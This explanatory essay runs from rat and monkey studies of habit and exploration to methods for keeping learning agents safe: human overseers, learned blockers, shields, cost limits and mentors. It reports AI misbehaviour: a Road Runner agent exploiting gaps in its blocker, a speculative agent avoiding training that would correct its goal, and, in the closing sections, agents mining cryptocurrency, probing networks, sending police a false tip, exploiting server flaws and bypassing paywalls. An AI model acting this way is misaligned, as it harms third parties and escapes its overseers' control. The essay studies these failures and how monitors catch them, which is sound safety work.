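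The researchers then used optogenetics, a technique that controls genetically modified brain cells with light, to disrupt the infralimbic cortex, a small area next to the prelimbic cortex. They turned the light on only during the runs, which took about three seconds each. The rats stopped running to the milk within three trials on average, and some on the first. According to NIMH's *Switching Off a Specific Brain Region Can Alter Ingrained Habits in Rats*, they ran to the sugar water instead. The disruption did not measurably change their ability to run or their appetite for the rewards.

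Over the following weeks the rats formed a new habit of going to the sugar-water side whatever the cue, even after the milk was safe again. When the researchers disrupted the same area again, the rats lost this new habit within about two trials. They went back to running to the milk on cue, so the first habit had evidently survived weeks of disuse.

Together, the two results suggest that the infralimbic cortex maintains the most recent habit and suppresses whatever competes with it. If the area stored the habit, that would explain the first result but not the second, in which the old habit returned while the area was disrupted. However, the milk no longer made the rats ill, so running to it on cue was also a sensible choice, and the direction of the runs alone can't show whether a habit or a plan had come back.

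Either way, this is strong causal evidence that a well-practised behaviour still depends on the cortex from one second to the next. The striatum, which lies beneath the cortex, also contributes. In an experiment described in Neuroscience News' *How the brain forms habits*, Adam Crego, Kyle Smith and colleagues briefly stimulated the dorsolateral striatum just as rats set off on a learned run. The rats ran faster and showed less of the hesitation that usually accompanies deliberation.

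### Seeking information or acting at random

A rat that drops a habit may turn to another known reward, as these did, or try something it knows little about. The second kind of choice is hard to measure because people usually choose the better option, so the option they know least about also tends to look worst. Someone who picks it may be curious or just careless.

Robert Wilson and colleagues solved this in 2014 with the horizon task. The player chooses between two slot machines, but the experimenter dictates the first four choices. These show either one result from one machine and three from the other, or two from each. The player then has either one free choice or six. A player with only one choice left can't use what it reveals, so any extra exploration in the longer games must come from the prospect of using the information in later choices.

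A simple formula separates the two ways of exploring:

probability of choosing a machine = 1 / (1 + exp[−(D + bonus) / noise]).

D is the machine's average payout so far minus the other machine's. The bonus adds value to the machine with fewer results, subtracts the same amount from the other, and is zero when both have shown two results. The example below uses invented bonus and noise levels for a machine that has averaged 5 points less than the other.

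| Player | Chance of choosing the worse-looking machine when it is less familiar | Chance when both are equally familiar |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus, noise 5 | 27% | 27% |
| Bonus 10, noise 5 | 73% | 27% |
| No bonus, noise 10 | 38% | 38% |

A preference for information changes only the first column and can lead people to choose the worse-looking machine more than half the time. Noise changes both columns but never raises the figure above 50%. In Wilson's experiment, people with six choices left showed both a stronger preference for information and more noise. They therefore combine something like UCB1's margin with something like a softmax temperature, and adjust both to how long the information will stay useful. The experimenters set the number of choices, so its effect on behaviour is causal, but this result doesn't show what happens in the brain.

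The two kinds of exploration also seem to depend on different brain areas. In 2017, Wojciech Zajkowski, Małgorzata Kossut and Wilson used magnetic stimulation to inhibit the right frontopolar cortex, the region at the front of the brain that Lee's team had linked to arbitration. People then sought less information, but their choices did not become less random. The Transmitter's *Wouldn't you like to know?* (2026) reports a related separation in mice, which seek information for its own sake and whose brains represent the desire for knowledge differently from the desire for a reward.

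Monkeys also explore strategically, but apparently not in quite the same way. Caroline Jahn, Jan Grohn and colleagues (2023) gave macaques a sequential choice task based on the same principle. When information could improve later choices, the monkeys relied less on the expected payout but were no more drawn to uncertain options, so the change looks more like added randomness than information-seeking. Brain scans showed related signals in the cingulate cortex, which lies above the connection between the two halves of the brain, and in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. These signals were strongest when a monkey chose a low-value option.

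In some rounds, the monkeys also saw the reward they would have received from the other option. Their strategic exploration then disappeared, as it should, because they no longer had to choose an option to learn about it. This is good evidence that the extra variety in their choices had served to gather information. The scans are correlational, and activity during a low-value choice could also reflect how difficult the choice was.

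### Adjusting a plan or abandoning it

With two slot machines, exploring means trying the other one. In most situations, though, a person follows a plan with several parts, and a bad result could mean that the plan needs a small correction, that it no longer applies, or that the person was unlucky. Philippe Domenech, Sylvain Rheims and Etienne Koechlin (2020) studied how people respond to such results in six epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The patients had to learn by trial and error which responses were correct. The correct responses occasionally changed without warning, and the feedback was sometimes misleading.

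Koechlin's theory is that people track the reliability of their current plan, meaning the probability that it still fits the situation, and look for a new one when it drops too low. Suppose a plan succeeds 90% of the time while it applies and 25% of the time after the rules have changed, and that someone is 95% sure it applies. After one failure, Bayes' rule gives

0.95 × 0.10 / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.75) = 0.72.

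A second failure lowers the probability that the plan is valid to 0.25. After the first failure, the plan is still more likely to be valid than not, so there is reason to adjust at most. An identical failure immediately afterwards is a reason to explore. These numbers are invented, but they show why the meaning of an outcome depends on what came before.

The recordings fit a two-stage division of labour within the medial prefrontal cortex. Before the outcome arrived, activity in the lower (ventral) part tracked how reliable the current plan was, and reflected whether the outcome would be used to improve the plan or treated as a possible reason to abandon it. The upper (dorsal) part responded after the outcome, when the patient either improved the plan or abandoned it. This resembles the informed triggers that let some game-playing agents switch between exploration and exploitation within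 an episode.

Electrodes inside the brain measure timing much better than scanners do, and the order of the two signals is the main support for the two-stage account. But the researchers recorded activity without changing it, in six people whose brains were not healthy. Kőszeghy, Xu and colleagues (2025) also used timing as evidence in their mouse study, *Medial prefrontal cortex activity precedes dorsomedial striatum in need for change*, in which the cortical signal came first. An earlier signal may cause the later one, or activity elsewhere may cause both.

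In 2025, Nir Asch, Hagai Bergman and colleagues reported giving monkeys a drug that blocks NMDA receptors, which brain cells use to receive signals from one another. The drug upset the monkeys' balance between exploring and exploiting, and electrical stimulation of the basal ganglia restored it. The basal ganglia can therefore influence how much an animal explores. But the experiment doesn't identify what sets the balance in a healthy brain, because stimulation affects many cells and connections at once, and here it corrected a disturbance caused by a drug.

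### When the prefrontal cortex blocks a better strategy

Most of these results support the familiar view that habits run in lower brain regions and the prefrontal cortex overrides them when necessary. In a mouse experiment published in *Science Advances* in 2026, Kai Lu, Robert Liu and colleagues at Emory University found the reverse.

Female mice retrieve pups that have strayed from the nest, and by default they search where they last found one. Researchers used this instinct in a T-shaped maze whose base served as the nest. A sound from the left or right arm told the mouse where the experimenter would deliver a pup. At first, mice ignored the sound and returned to the arm where they had last found a pup, a strategy known as win-stay. Emory News' *How mice learn to think out of the box* (2026) reports that half of the 12 mice had switched to following the sound by day four, and all of them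 by day eight.

In other mice, the researchers silenced one brain area with a drug that acts only on genetically modified cells. Mice with a silenced auditory cortex, which processes sound, learned the new strategy less well, as expected. The researchers expected mice with a silenced medial prefrontal cortex to choose more randomly, but most of these mice learned to follow the sound in only two or three days. When the area became active again, they went back to win-stay.

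This is causal evidence that the medial prefrontal cortex favoured the old strategy. It is less clear whether the region slowed learning itself. The return to win-stay suggests that the mice could know what the sound meant and still not act on it, so silencing may have stopped the old strategy from competing when the mice chose. *Instinct vs Insight* (Liu, Wong and colleagues, 2025), a conference abstract from the same group, describes a model in which the two strategies compete. The model accurately predicted both the normal learning curves and the effect of silencing. Recordings were consistent with the model, since a prefrontal signal tied to win-stay faded during learning while an auditory signal tied to the sound grew.

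Other experiments on the same region suggest a different conclusion. *Stage-Dependent Effects of "Too Little and Too Much" Medial Prefrontal Activity on Reversal Learning in Rats* (2026) tested rats on a task in which the correct response repeatedly reverses. Inhibiting the medial prefrontal cortex impaired early reversals and increased win-stay and "sticky" choices leading up to learning. Making the area overactive impaired late reversals.

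The Emory researchers suggest that the medial prefrontal cortex keeps attention on past experience and future plans. That would explain why silencing it helps when the animal can rely on a sound it is hearing, and hurts when the animal has to work out a new rule from its recent results. It doesn't explain why win-stay, which also depends on remembering the last result, increased in the rats. The difference may come from the species, the exact area silenced, or the contrast between an instinct and a trained rule. The prefrontal cortex includes several areas with different effects, and earlier work had already shown that damage to the prelimbic and infralimbic cortex has opposite results.

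Recordings from individual neurons narrow this down. In *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice*, Lebedeva, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained ten mice to turn a wheel left or right for a drink. One direction produced a drink 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the probabilities swapped after 125 to 175 trials. The mice needed about eleven trials to notice a swap and earned a reward on 62% of trials. An ideal player would need about two trials to notice and would earn a reward on 77%.

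The researchers explained the choices with two running averages:

log odds of turning right = P + R + a fixed preference for one side.

R rises when a right turn is rewarded or a left turn is not. P rises with every right turn, rewarded or not. If a series of right turns has raised P to 1.5 but recent failures have lowered R to −0.5, the log odds of a right turn are 1 (ignoring the fixed preference), and the mouse still turns right 73% of the time. In the fitted model, P could have more than three times as much influence as R.

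Of nearly 20,000 recorded neurons, almost all of those whose activity reflected P before the choice were in the front part of the secondary motor cortex. Switching this area off with light during the choice made the mice less repetitive and slower. Switching off the medial prefrontal cortex during the choice had no effect, but switching it off after the outcome for several trials in a row slowed learning from reward. Because the recordings and the interventions are consistent, this is some of the best evidence that repetition and learning from reward have different sources in the brain.

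*Medial prefrontal cortex encodes but is not required to generate goal-directed actions under threat* (2026) found signals in the medial prefrontal cortex for actions that mice took in response to warning cues, but inhibiting the area hardly affected those actions. Activity that tracks a decision may therefore not be needed to make it, and the results from Domenech's patients, Lee's volunteers and the macaques don't rule this out.

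### Are there really two systems?

The division into a habitual and a planning system has been productive, but parts of it are disputed. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) found that prediction errors in the lower striatum reflected both stored values and planning, in roughly the proportions that explained each person's choices. They had expected these errors to reflect stored values alone. Even the 2005 proposal treated strict separation as a simplification. A planner can search a few steps ahead and use stored values for the rest, as chess programs do, in which case the two systems are not clearly separate.

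Researchers also disagree about what a habit contains. In the 2005 account, it is a stored estimate of reward. Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig argued in 2019 that habits may contain no values and come simply from repetition. If an action stops being rewarded, a stored value should fall each time the animal performs it, whereas a habit of repetition should grow stronger. P in the wheel experiment follows the second pattern, and the five best of the 13 models that Lebedeva and colleagues compared all included repetition. Their simulations suggest that repetition also brought these mice more reward. Because the mice responded weakly to reward, repetition kept them from abandoning a good choice at random, an advantage it would not have given a better learner.

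The devaluation test also has a weakness, since it identifies a habit by a lack of change in behavior. A rat that keeps pressing may be acting from habit, or it may have tried to plan and failed to recall that the food had made it ill. Long training reliably produces habits in rats, but this has been hard to reproduce in people. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in which long training failed to produce habits in people.

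Finally, an intervention can change which strategy an animal uses without affecting the mechanism that arbitrates between strategies. *Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty* (2025) studied monkeys that could choose an object by its appearance or location. Monkeys with damage to the ventral striatum relied more on location and responded faster, perhaps because tracking objects takes more effort. Changing one parameter of the model could explain this without assuming that arbitration was impaired. The results from the Emory mice may have a similar explanation. Silencing their prefrontal cortex may have disabled a higher-level controller that enforced the old strategy, or it may only have weakened the memory of where the last pup was, leaving the sound as the best remaining guide.

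## Blocking dangerous actions while an agent learns

An animal can usually drop an outdated habit by trying alternatives, and a bad try does little harm. But some actions do so much damage that an agent should never take them. Ordinary trial and error can't ensure this, because the agent learns that an action is bad by taking it or a similar one.

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested whether a person could prevent every such mistake by watching the agent. They left the definition of a catastrophe to the person, who blocks anything that would be unacceptable even at the start of training. A car may drive slowly while it learns, for example, but it must never hit a pedestrian. The method has four steps:

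1. The agent proposes an action, and the person checks it before the game carries it out.
2. If the action would be catastrophic, the person replaces it with a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty.
3. After about four and a half hours, the researchers train a neural network, called the blocker, to imitate the person's decisions.
4. The blocker takes over and never stops checking the agent's actions.

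Atari agents normally die millions of times in training and nobody minds, so the researchers chose certain outcomes to count as catastrophes.

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle moves close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The player shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The player loses a life on the first level | One death per 10,000 frames instead of one per 200 |

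Without oversight, the agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With it, they still learned to play Pong and Space Invaders well. The researchers had chosen catastrophes that a different action could prevent at the last moment, so the overseer needed no skill at the game. Losing a point in Pong would have been much harder to prevent, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier.

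### Why penalties alone did not work

Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that received penalties for catastrophes but weren't blocked from causing them after the person stopped watching. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the most reward an agent could earn in an episode. The agents learned to avoid most catastrophes but kept causing some in all three games.

In Pong, the researchers traced this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses earlier learning as it trains on new experience. Once the agent stays away from the bottom of the screen, its recent experience includes few examples of the penalty there, and later updates can erase what it learned. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

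Random choice was not the main reason the blocked Pong agent proposed catastrophic actions. The agent proposed about 0.012 per episode during normal training, and 0.079 when it always took its most probable action. Switching off learning reduced the rate to 0.003, and making both changes brought it to zero. An agent that keeps learning therefore needs a blocker that stays on.

### An agent that found a gap in the blocker

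Agents in Road Runner often learn to die on purpose. Dying at the right moment lets them repeat part of the first level, which earns them more points than the harder second level. An early version of the blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to move to the top right corner and wait for the Coyote to kill it there. The blocker didn't prevent this, presumably because the corner looked different from its training examples, and the death rate rose until it was almost as high as without oversight.

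The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the blocker's 20,000 training frames. After retraining, the death rate fell to a twentieth of its previous level.

The agent found the blocker's mistakes without needing to know that the blocker existed. It tried many things at random, and training reinforced those that earned more points, including deaths that the blocker had missed. A blocker's accuracy on past examples can therefore overstate how well it protects, because an agent in training will come to exploit the mistakes that earn it points. In Pong, where the forbidden zone is easy to recognise, the blocker stopped every agent the researchers tried, even one they had previously rewarded for entering the zone.

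### What the watching costs

Saunders and colleagues estimated the labour with a simple formula:

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed to train the blocker.

For Pong this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or a little over four hours. The untrained agent attempted catastrophes often, so examples accumulated quickly. Supervising a more careful agent this way would take longer. If the agent had already learned to avoid catastrophes, it would attempt one only about every 100,000 observations, and collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days.

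A person must also watch for longer when the agent reaches some dangers only after much exploration. If walking off a ledge in Montezuma's Revenge counted as a catastrophe, a person might have to watch for 100 million frames before the agent had reached all the rooms with ledges, which the researchers estimate would take a year or more. They suggest letting the person rest while the agent is in familiar areas, but the program that decides when to call the person back must then never miss a new danger.

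*UniIntervene++* (2026) gives more of this work to a second learner. In its system for real robots, an intervention agent learns alongside the robot's policy and decides when to take over, which correction to make and when to return control. A person can still take over as a last resort. The intervention agent saves human labour, but while it is still learning, it isn't guaranteed to catch a danger it hasn't encountered before.

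### A shield computed from a model

If the rules of a system are known, an algorithm can work out in advance which actions are dangerous. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) builds a shield from a safety rule written in formal logic and a rough model of what the environment might do. The shield either replaces any unsafe action the agent proposes or gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from.

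Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. When the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The tank must never overflow or run dry.

The algorithm treats this as a game in which the environment always makes the worst move that the model allows. It finds every situation from which the controller can stay safe indefinitely, and the shield forbids any action that might lead to a situation outside this group. If the valve opens at 94 litres and nobody draws water, 6 litres may flow in before the valve can close, which fills the tank. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. A rule based only on the next second would allow the valve to open at 97 litres, when it would be too late to prevent an overflow.

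Within these limits, the learner can experiment freely. In the example, it has to find out which water level uses the least energy. Nobody knows this beforehand, and the shield works without this information. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if some environment that fits the model could then break the safety rule, whatever the agent did afterwards.

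The shield guarantees that the safety rule holds at every step from the start of training, however badly the agent learns, but only if the model covers everything the environment can do. If a broken valve lets in 3 litres per second, a rate the model left out, the tank can overflow even with the shield on. The model can be crude, since it needs no probabilities, but someone has to write it, which is feasible for a water tank and much harder for a street full of pedestrians.

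### A limit on average harm

Another approach lets the agent learn about harm from experience but limits how much it may cause. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed this as the standard way to formulate safe exploration. The agent receives a reward and, separately, a cost, such as 1 for each collision. It has to

maximise expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ d,

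where d is the permitted cost per episode. A common way to enforce the limit is an adjustable penalty, known as a Lagrange multiplier. The policy maximises reward − λ × cost, and after each batch of episodes the program updates the penalty:

new λ = λ + η × (average cost − d), but never below zero.

Suppose the limit is 25 and η is 0.01. If the agent averages a cost of 40, λ rises by 0.15, and if it averages 15, λ falls by 0.1. The penalty works like a simple higher-level controller. OpenAI, quoted by the technology publisher Packt, describes the approach as "we pick outcomes, and let algorithms figure out the trade-offs". Nobody has to decide beforehand how many points a collision is worth, as they would with a fixed penalty.

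OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a set of simulated environments for comparing such methods. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning in a Simulated Robotic Arm* (2023), which added an arm to it, the original robots were a simple point, a car and a four-legged walker. They have to reach goals, press buttons or push objects while avoiding hazards and vases.

OpenAI wanted algorithms that are safe while they learn, such as a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any. An adjustable penalty can't ensure this by itself, because its weight, λ, rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit on harm. Even after training, that limit applies to the average across episodes, so an agent limited to one collision per episode may have none in 99 episodes and 100 in the next.

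A limit of zero creates a different problem. Costs can't be negative, so average cost − d is never below zero, and λ can rise but never fall. The penalty may then become so large that the agent gives up the task. *SB-TRPO* (2025) proposes a method for such hard limits and compares it with ten others in a successor to Safety Gym, with the permitted cost set to zero. Its ranking disregards methods whose probability of being safe is below 50%. That threshold may be reasonable for comparing algorithms, but meeting it falls far short of preventing every accident.

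| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Human overseer | Constant attention and enough time to react | No catastrophe that the person recognises in time |
| Learned blocker | Many labelled examples | Nothing in unfamiliar situations, though it may work well in practice |
| Shield | A safety rule and a model that covers all possible behaviour | The rule holds at every step, during and after training |
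| Adjustable penalty | A measurable cost and experience of harm | At best, average harm near the limit once training has settled |

### What to tell a learner after overriding it

Suppose a robot at the top of a staircase chooses to drive forward, but the shield makes it turn around instead, and turning around earns a reward of 1. The robot then has to learn from a step in which it did not take the action it chose.

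| What the robot learns about "forward" | Effect on its estimated value | Later behaviour without forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because it learns only about the action it took | Stays the same | Keeps proposing it if the old estimate was high |
| That it earned 1, the reward for turning | Moves towards 1 | Has no reason to prefer turning |
| That it earned a penalty of −1 | Moves towards −1 | Stops proposing it |

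The first row shows how a blocked habit can persist. If driving forward earned the robot 5 points before someone removed a safety gate, its estimate stays at 5 and it proposes the same move every time. Because the move is blocked, the robot never falls and never learns that falling is bad. Rats in a devaluation test similarly keep pressing a lever because no food arrives to correct the stored value.

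Alshiekh and colleagues discuss the other two choices. Crediting the proposal with the replacement's reward is harmless as long as the shield works, because "forward" now means "turn". But the robot never has to learn about stairs, so if someone removes the shield or copies the policy to a robot without one, it may drive off the landing. The other choice, a penalty, teaches the robot to avoid the stairs without ever falling. The researchers warn that the final policy may still contain unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on in either case. Unsafe actions can remain, for example, through the forgetting that Saunders and colleagues found in Pong.

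*UniIntervene++* describes RLIF, an earlier method for human-supervised robots that gives the robot a negative reward when a person intervenes. The person has to recognise trouble but doesn't have to correct it well. Another system, HIL-SERL, also stores the person's corrections as demonstrations, so the robot learns what to do as well as what to avoid.

Penalizing blocked actions also trains the agent on the overseer's errors, though. If a cautious blocker stops many harmless actions, the agent learns to avoid those too. A harmful action that the blocker misses brings no penalty, and if it also earns points, as dying did in Road Runner, training makes it more frequent. A penalty is therefore a useful addition to a reliable blocker, but with an unreliable one it can steer the agent toward harmful actions that go unblocked.

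### When an untried action may be a trap

All these methods require someone who knows, or can recognise, what is dangerous. An agent without such help faces a harder problem. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates it with a choice called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads permanently to high reward and the other to low reward. The agent can't go back, and nothing indicates which action is which.

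Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 per step in Heaven and 0 otherwise, and takes the left action with probability p. Over T steps, it loses pT on average if Heaven is on the right and (1 − p)T if Heaven is on the left. At least one of these losses is T/2 or more, so no rule for choosing can guarantee that the average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

The problem remains even when the agent has a safe alternative. Suppose the agent can stay where it is and receive a reward of 0.5 per step, or try a single untried action that leads to either Heaven or Hell. Compared with the better choice, staying loses 0.5 per step if the action leads to Heaven, and trying the action loses 0.5 per step if it leads to Hell. The agent can't guarantee both that it will find every opportunity and that it will avoid every disaster, because finding every opportunity requires trying the action.

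Most guarantees for exploration avoid this problem by assumption. The guarantee for UCRL2, for instance, assumes that there are no traps. Other results assume that the agent is reset at intervals. Some measure the agent's loss only against what it could still earn from its current state, so an agent stuck in a bad state it can't leave counts as perfect, because no action there would earn more.

### Destroyed or incapacitated

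Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that even this lenient standard is dangerous. They studied asymptotically optimal agents, which eventually do as well as possible from wherever they are, in any environment a computer could simulate. Their theorem also assumes that the real environment meets a condition called No Heaven, under which no course of action has a value that approaches the maximum, so the agent can never settle into near-perfect rewards for ever.

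Under these assumptions, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event is inaccessible if, from some time on, the agent has no recognisable opportunity to cause it with more than a negligible probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in the paper's term, incapacitated.

The proof has two steps. The first shows that an asymptotically optimal agent must try every behaviour infinitely often, as long as it keeps getting the chance. Suppose the agent tries some behaviour 50 times and then never again, despite having more opportunities. Another possible world looks identical up to that point but gives maximum reward forever once the agent tries the behaviour a 51st time. The agent would miss this reward and so would not be asymptotically optimal there. Since it can't tell the two worlds apart, it has to try the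 behaviour again in the real one, and the same argument applies after every later try.

Second, if each try destroys the agent with a probability of at least ε, its chance of surviving n separate tries is at most

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.001, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 tries and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000. The chance goes to zero as the number of tries, n, grows. A weaker version of the theorem covers agents that are optimal only on average over time, and applies to dangers that remain accessible for a fixed share of the time.

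The theorem shows that asymptotic optimality is the wrong goal in a dangerous world, not that every learner is doomed. An agent that weighs the expected gain from each experiment may reasonably stop exploring. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 0.5 at every step, and an alternative might start to give a reward of 1 at some unknown time. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent should try the alternative at the start. After a failure at step 100, however, the chance that the alternative will ever give that reward has dropped to about 1%. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, compared with 0.5 for the safe action. Given its evidence, the agent is right to stop, even though it may be missing a larger reward.

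"Incapacitated" may be too strong a word for an agent that is kept from only one form of destruction. Most people would call a locked room that keeps a robot away from a cliff a precaution. Cohen and colleagues reply that an advanced agent in the real world, such as a person or an autopilot, would lose many other abilities if it lost every means of self-destruction. The size of the loss depends on the task. A water-tank controller loses almost nothing when it can't cause an overflow, but the only way to make a pilot unable to crash is to stop the pilot from flying.

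### Letting a mentor explore

The same paper proposes an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee keeps a probability distribution over possible environments and over the mentor's possible policies. The more it expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it takes the action that looks best given its current beliefs.

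Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee defers to its mentor less and less often and eventually does at least as well as the mentor. The proof requires that the true environment and the mentor's true policy be among the possibilities Mentee considers. Mentee must also give most weight to rewards within a limited stretch of the future, as it does with a fixed discount factor.

They tested an approximate version on a ten-by-ten grid with reward dispensers and traps. An agent that enters a trap loses 30 points at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps and collected more reward than the mentor did, because it returned to the dispensers once it had found them. It also beat three asymptotically optimal agents, including one based on Thompson sampling. All three explored until they fell into traps.

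If an overseer can recognise every risky proposal, blocking is better than exploring through a mentor, because it leaves the agent free the rest of the time. But a person may fail to see the danger in a long, unfamiliar series of actions. The same person, acting as mentor, would probably never carry out that series, so an agent like Mentee, which explores only through the mentor, would not try it as an experiment. Mentee may still take a deadly action while exploiting if it wrongly believes that action is the best one.

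### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

An agent can also decide for itself when it needs advice. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved that, in general, an agent either asks a mentor constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn from examples in an ordinary, harmless setting, the agent can also learn it in a dangerous setting while asking less and less often.

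That result covered only avoiding catastrophe, which an agent might do without achieving anything useful. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues also covers reward. Their agent mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm, but asks the mentor when the current situation is unlike any it has seen. Over time, its average loss per step relative to the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks a question both shrink towards zero, even with infinitely many possible situations and no resets.

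This requires a reliable measure of similarity, because the agent has to assume that advice from one situation carries over to others nearby. The bound on the loss also gets much weaker as situations become more complex. It grows as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

where n is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. With one dimension, the agent needs 16 times as many steps to halve the guaranteed average loss. With ten dimensions, it needs about four million times as many. A camera image has thousands of dimensions, so the theorem shows that safe and useful learning is possible in principle without saying how fast a real robot could achieve it.

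The agent is also judged against the mentor, so if it walks into a trap that the mentor walks into too, it counts as having lost nothing. Someone also has to be available to take over. A surgeon can do this for a robot in an operating theatre, but an operator on Earth cannot do it in time for a robot on Mars, where a reply takes many minutes.

### Foresight

People avoid many dangers without trying them or asking each time. Saunders and colleagues point out that chemists know to avoid certain substances even if no one has ever been exposed to them. Someone can also refuse a highly addictive drug because they foresee that it would change what they want. Some AI safety researchers expect that a capable agent with a model of the world would similarly explore where it expected to benefit and avoid experiences that might replace its present goals.

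This is consistent with the argument from traps, which assumes that the agent cannot tell a dangerous action from a promising one. An agent with general knowledge often can. But foresight helps only if it controls which actions the agent explores. Epsilon-greedy sometimes picks actions at random, regardless of what the agent predicts, so the agent would eventually take the drug even if it clearly foresaw the result.

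An agent can also use foresight to protect its existing goals, which may not be the ones its designers intended. Suppose an agent has learned to look for green arrows, but its designers wanted it to reach the end of each maze, where the arrow happened to be. The agent has good reason to explore new mazes, but no reason of its own to find out which goal its designers meant. It might avoid training that would correct the mistake. The drug example therefore explains how an agent might behave, but it is not by itself a plan for making an agent safe.

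An agent can also foresee harm and still act. In a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic edited the record of an exercise to include stronger signs that the setting was real. Claude Mythos 5 recognised that real harm was now more likely but still took offensive actions. Anthropic notes that in the incidents it assessed, the models kept to the exercises they had been given and sometimes tried to stop the task.

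### Language-model agents on real networks

Language-model agents have a great deal of knowledge about danger, but they also act in environments that nobody can model completely. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper about Alibaba's agent ROME, reports an early case. One morning, a firewall raised severe alerts about traffic from the team's training servers. The traffic included attempts to reach internal network resources and activity that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside attacker. The logs then showed that the agent itself had started the actions during reinforcement learning and had diverted processors from training to mining.

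The paper concludes that such behaviour can arise spontaneously when reinforcement learning optimises an agent that can use tools and run code. It does not establish why this agent behaved that way. The logs would look much the same whether the agent planned the behaviour or discovered it by accident and training then reinforced it. The first warning came from ordinary security software, and watching the agent's reward would not have revealed the problem. Afterwards, the team built a system to test how the agent responds when realistic hazards are added to otherwise harmless tasks.

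In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed unintended actions by its Claude models on real websites. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that during a test on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, and the model sent the police an invented tip through the page's form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that the police treated the tip as spam and did not investigate it. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

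Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The model was not learning during this test, but the case shows a weakness of any list of forbidden actions, including a formal shield. Such a list can block only the actions its writers thought of, and an agent with an open-ended task will find others. A list of permitted actions, such as reading pages without sending anything, would have prevented the tip but also many of the tasks the test was meant to cover.

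Other models in the same disclosure exploited software flaws on outside servers and bypassed restrictions to reach data offered only for a fee. Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) also reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. According to Bot Mutiny, the ban will last until Anthropic confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

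Anthropic and OpenAI had already introduced automatic overseers by then. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape or aggressively probe a test environment, and for unexpected internet access. It blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. This resembles the blocker from the Atari experiments, except that the agent can't try a variation in the same task. The classifier probably would not have stopped the false tip, because it does not look for a model filling in a form on a page it was supposed to visit.

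According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's monitoring alerts its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and automatically pauses the model if they can't resolve the alert in that time. This gives people time to use their judgement and can still stop an agent from using up computing power for days. But only a check beforehand can prevent actions that do immediate damage, such as sending a message or deleting a file.
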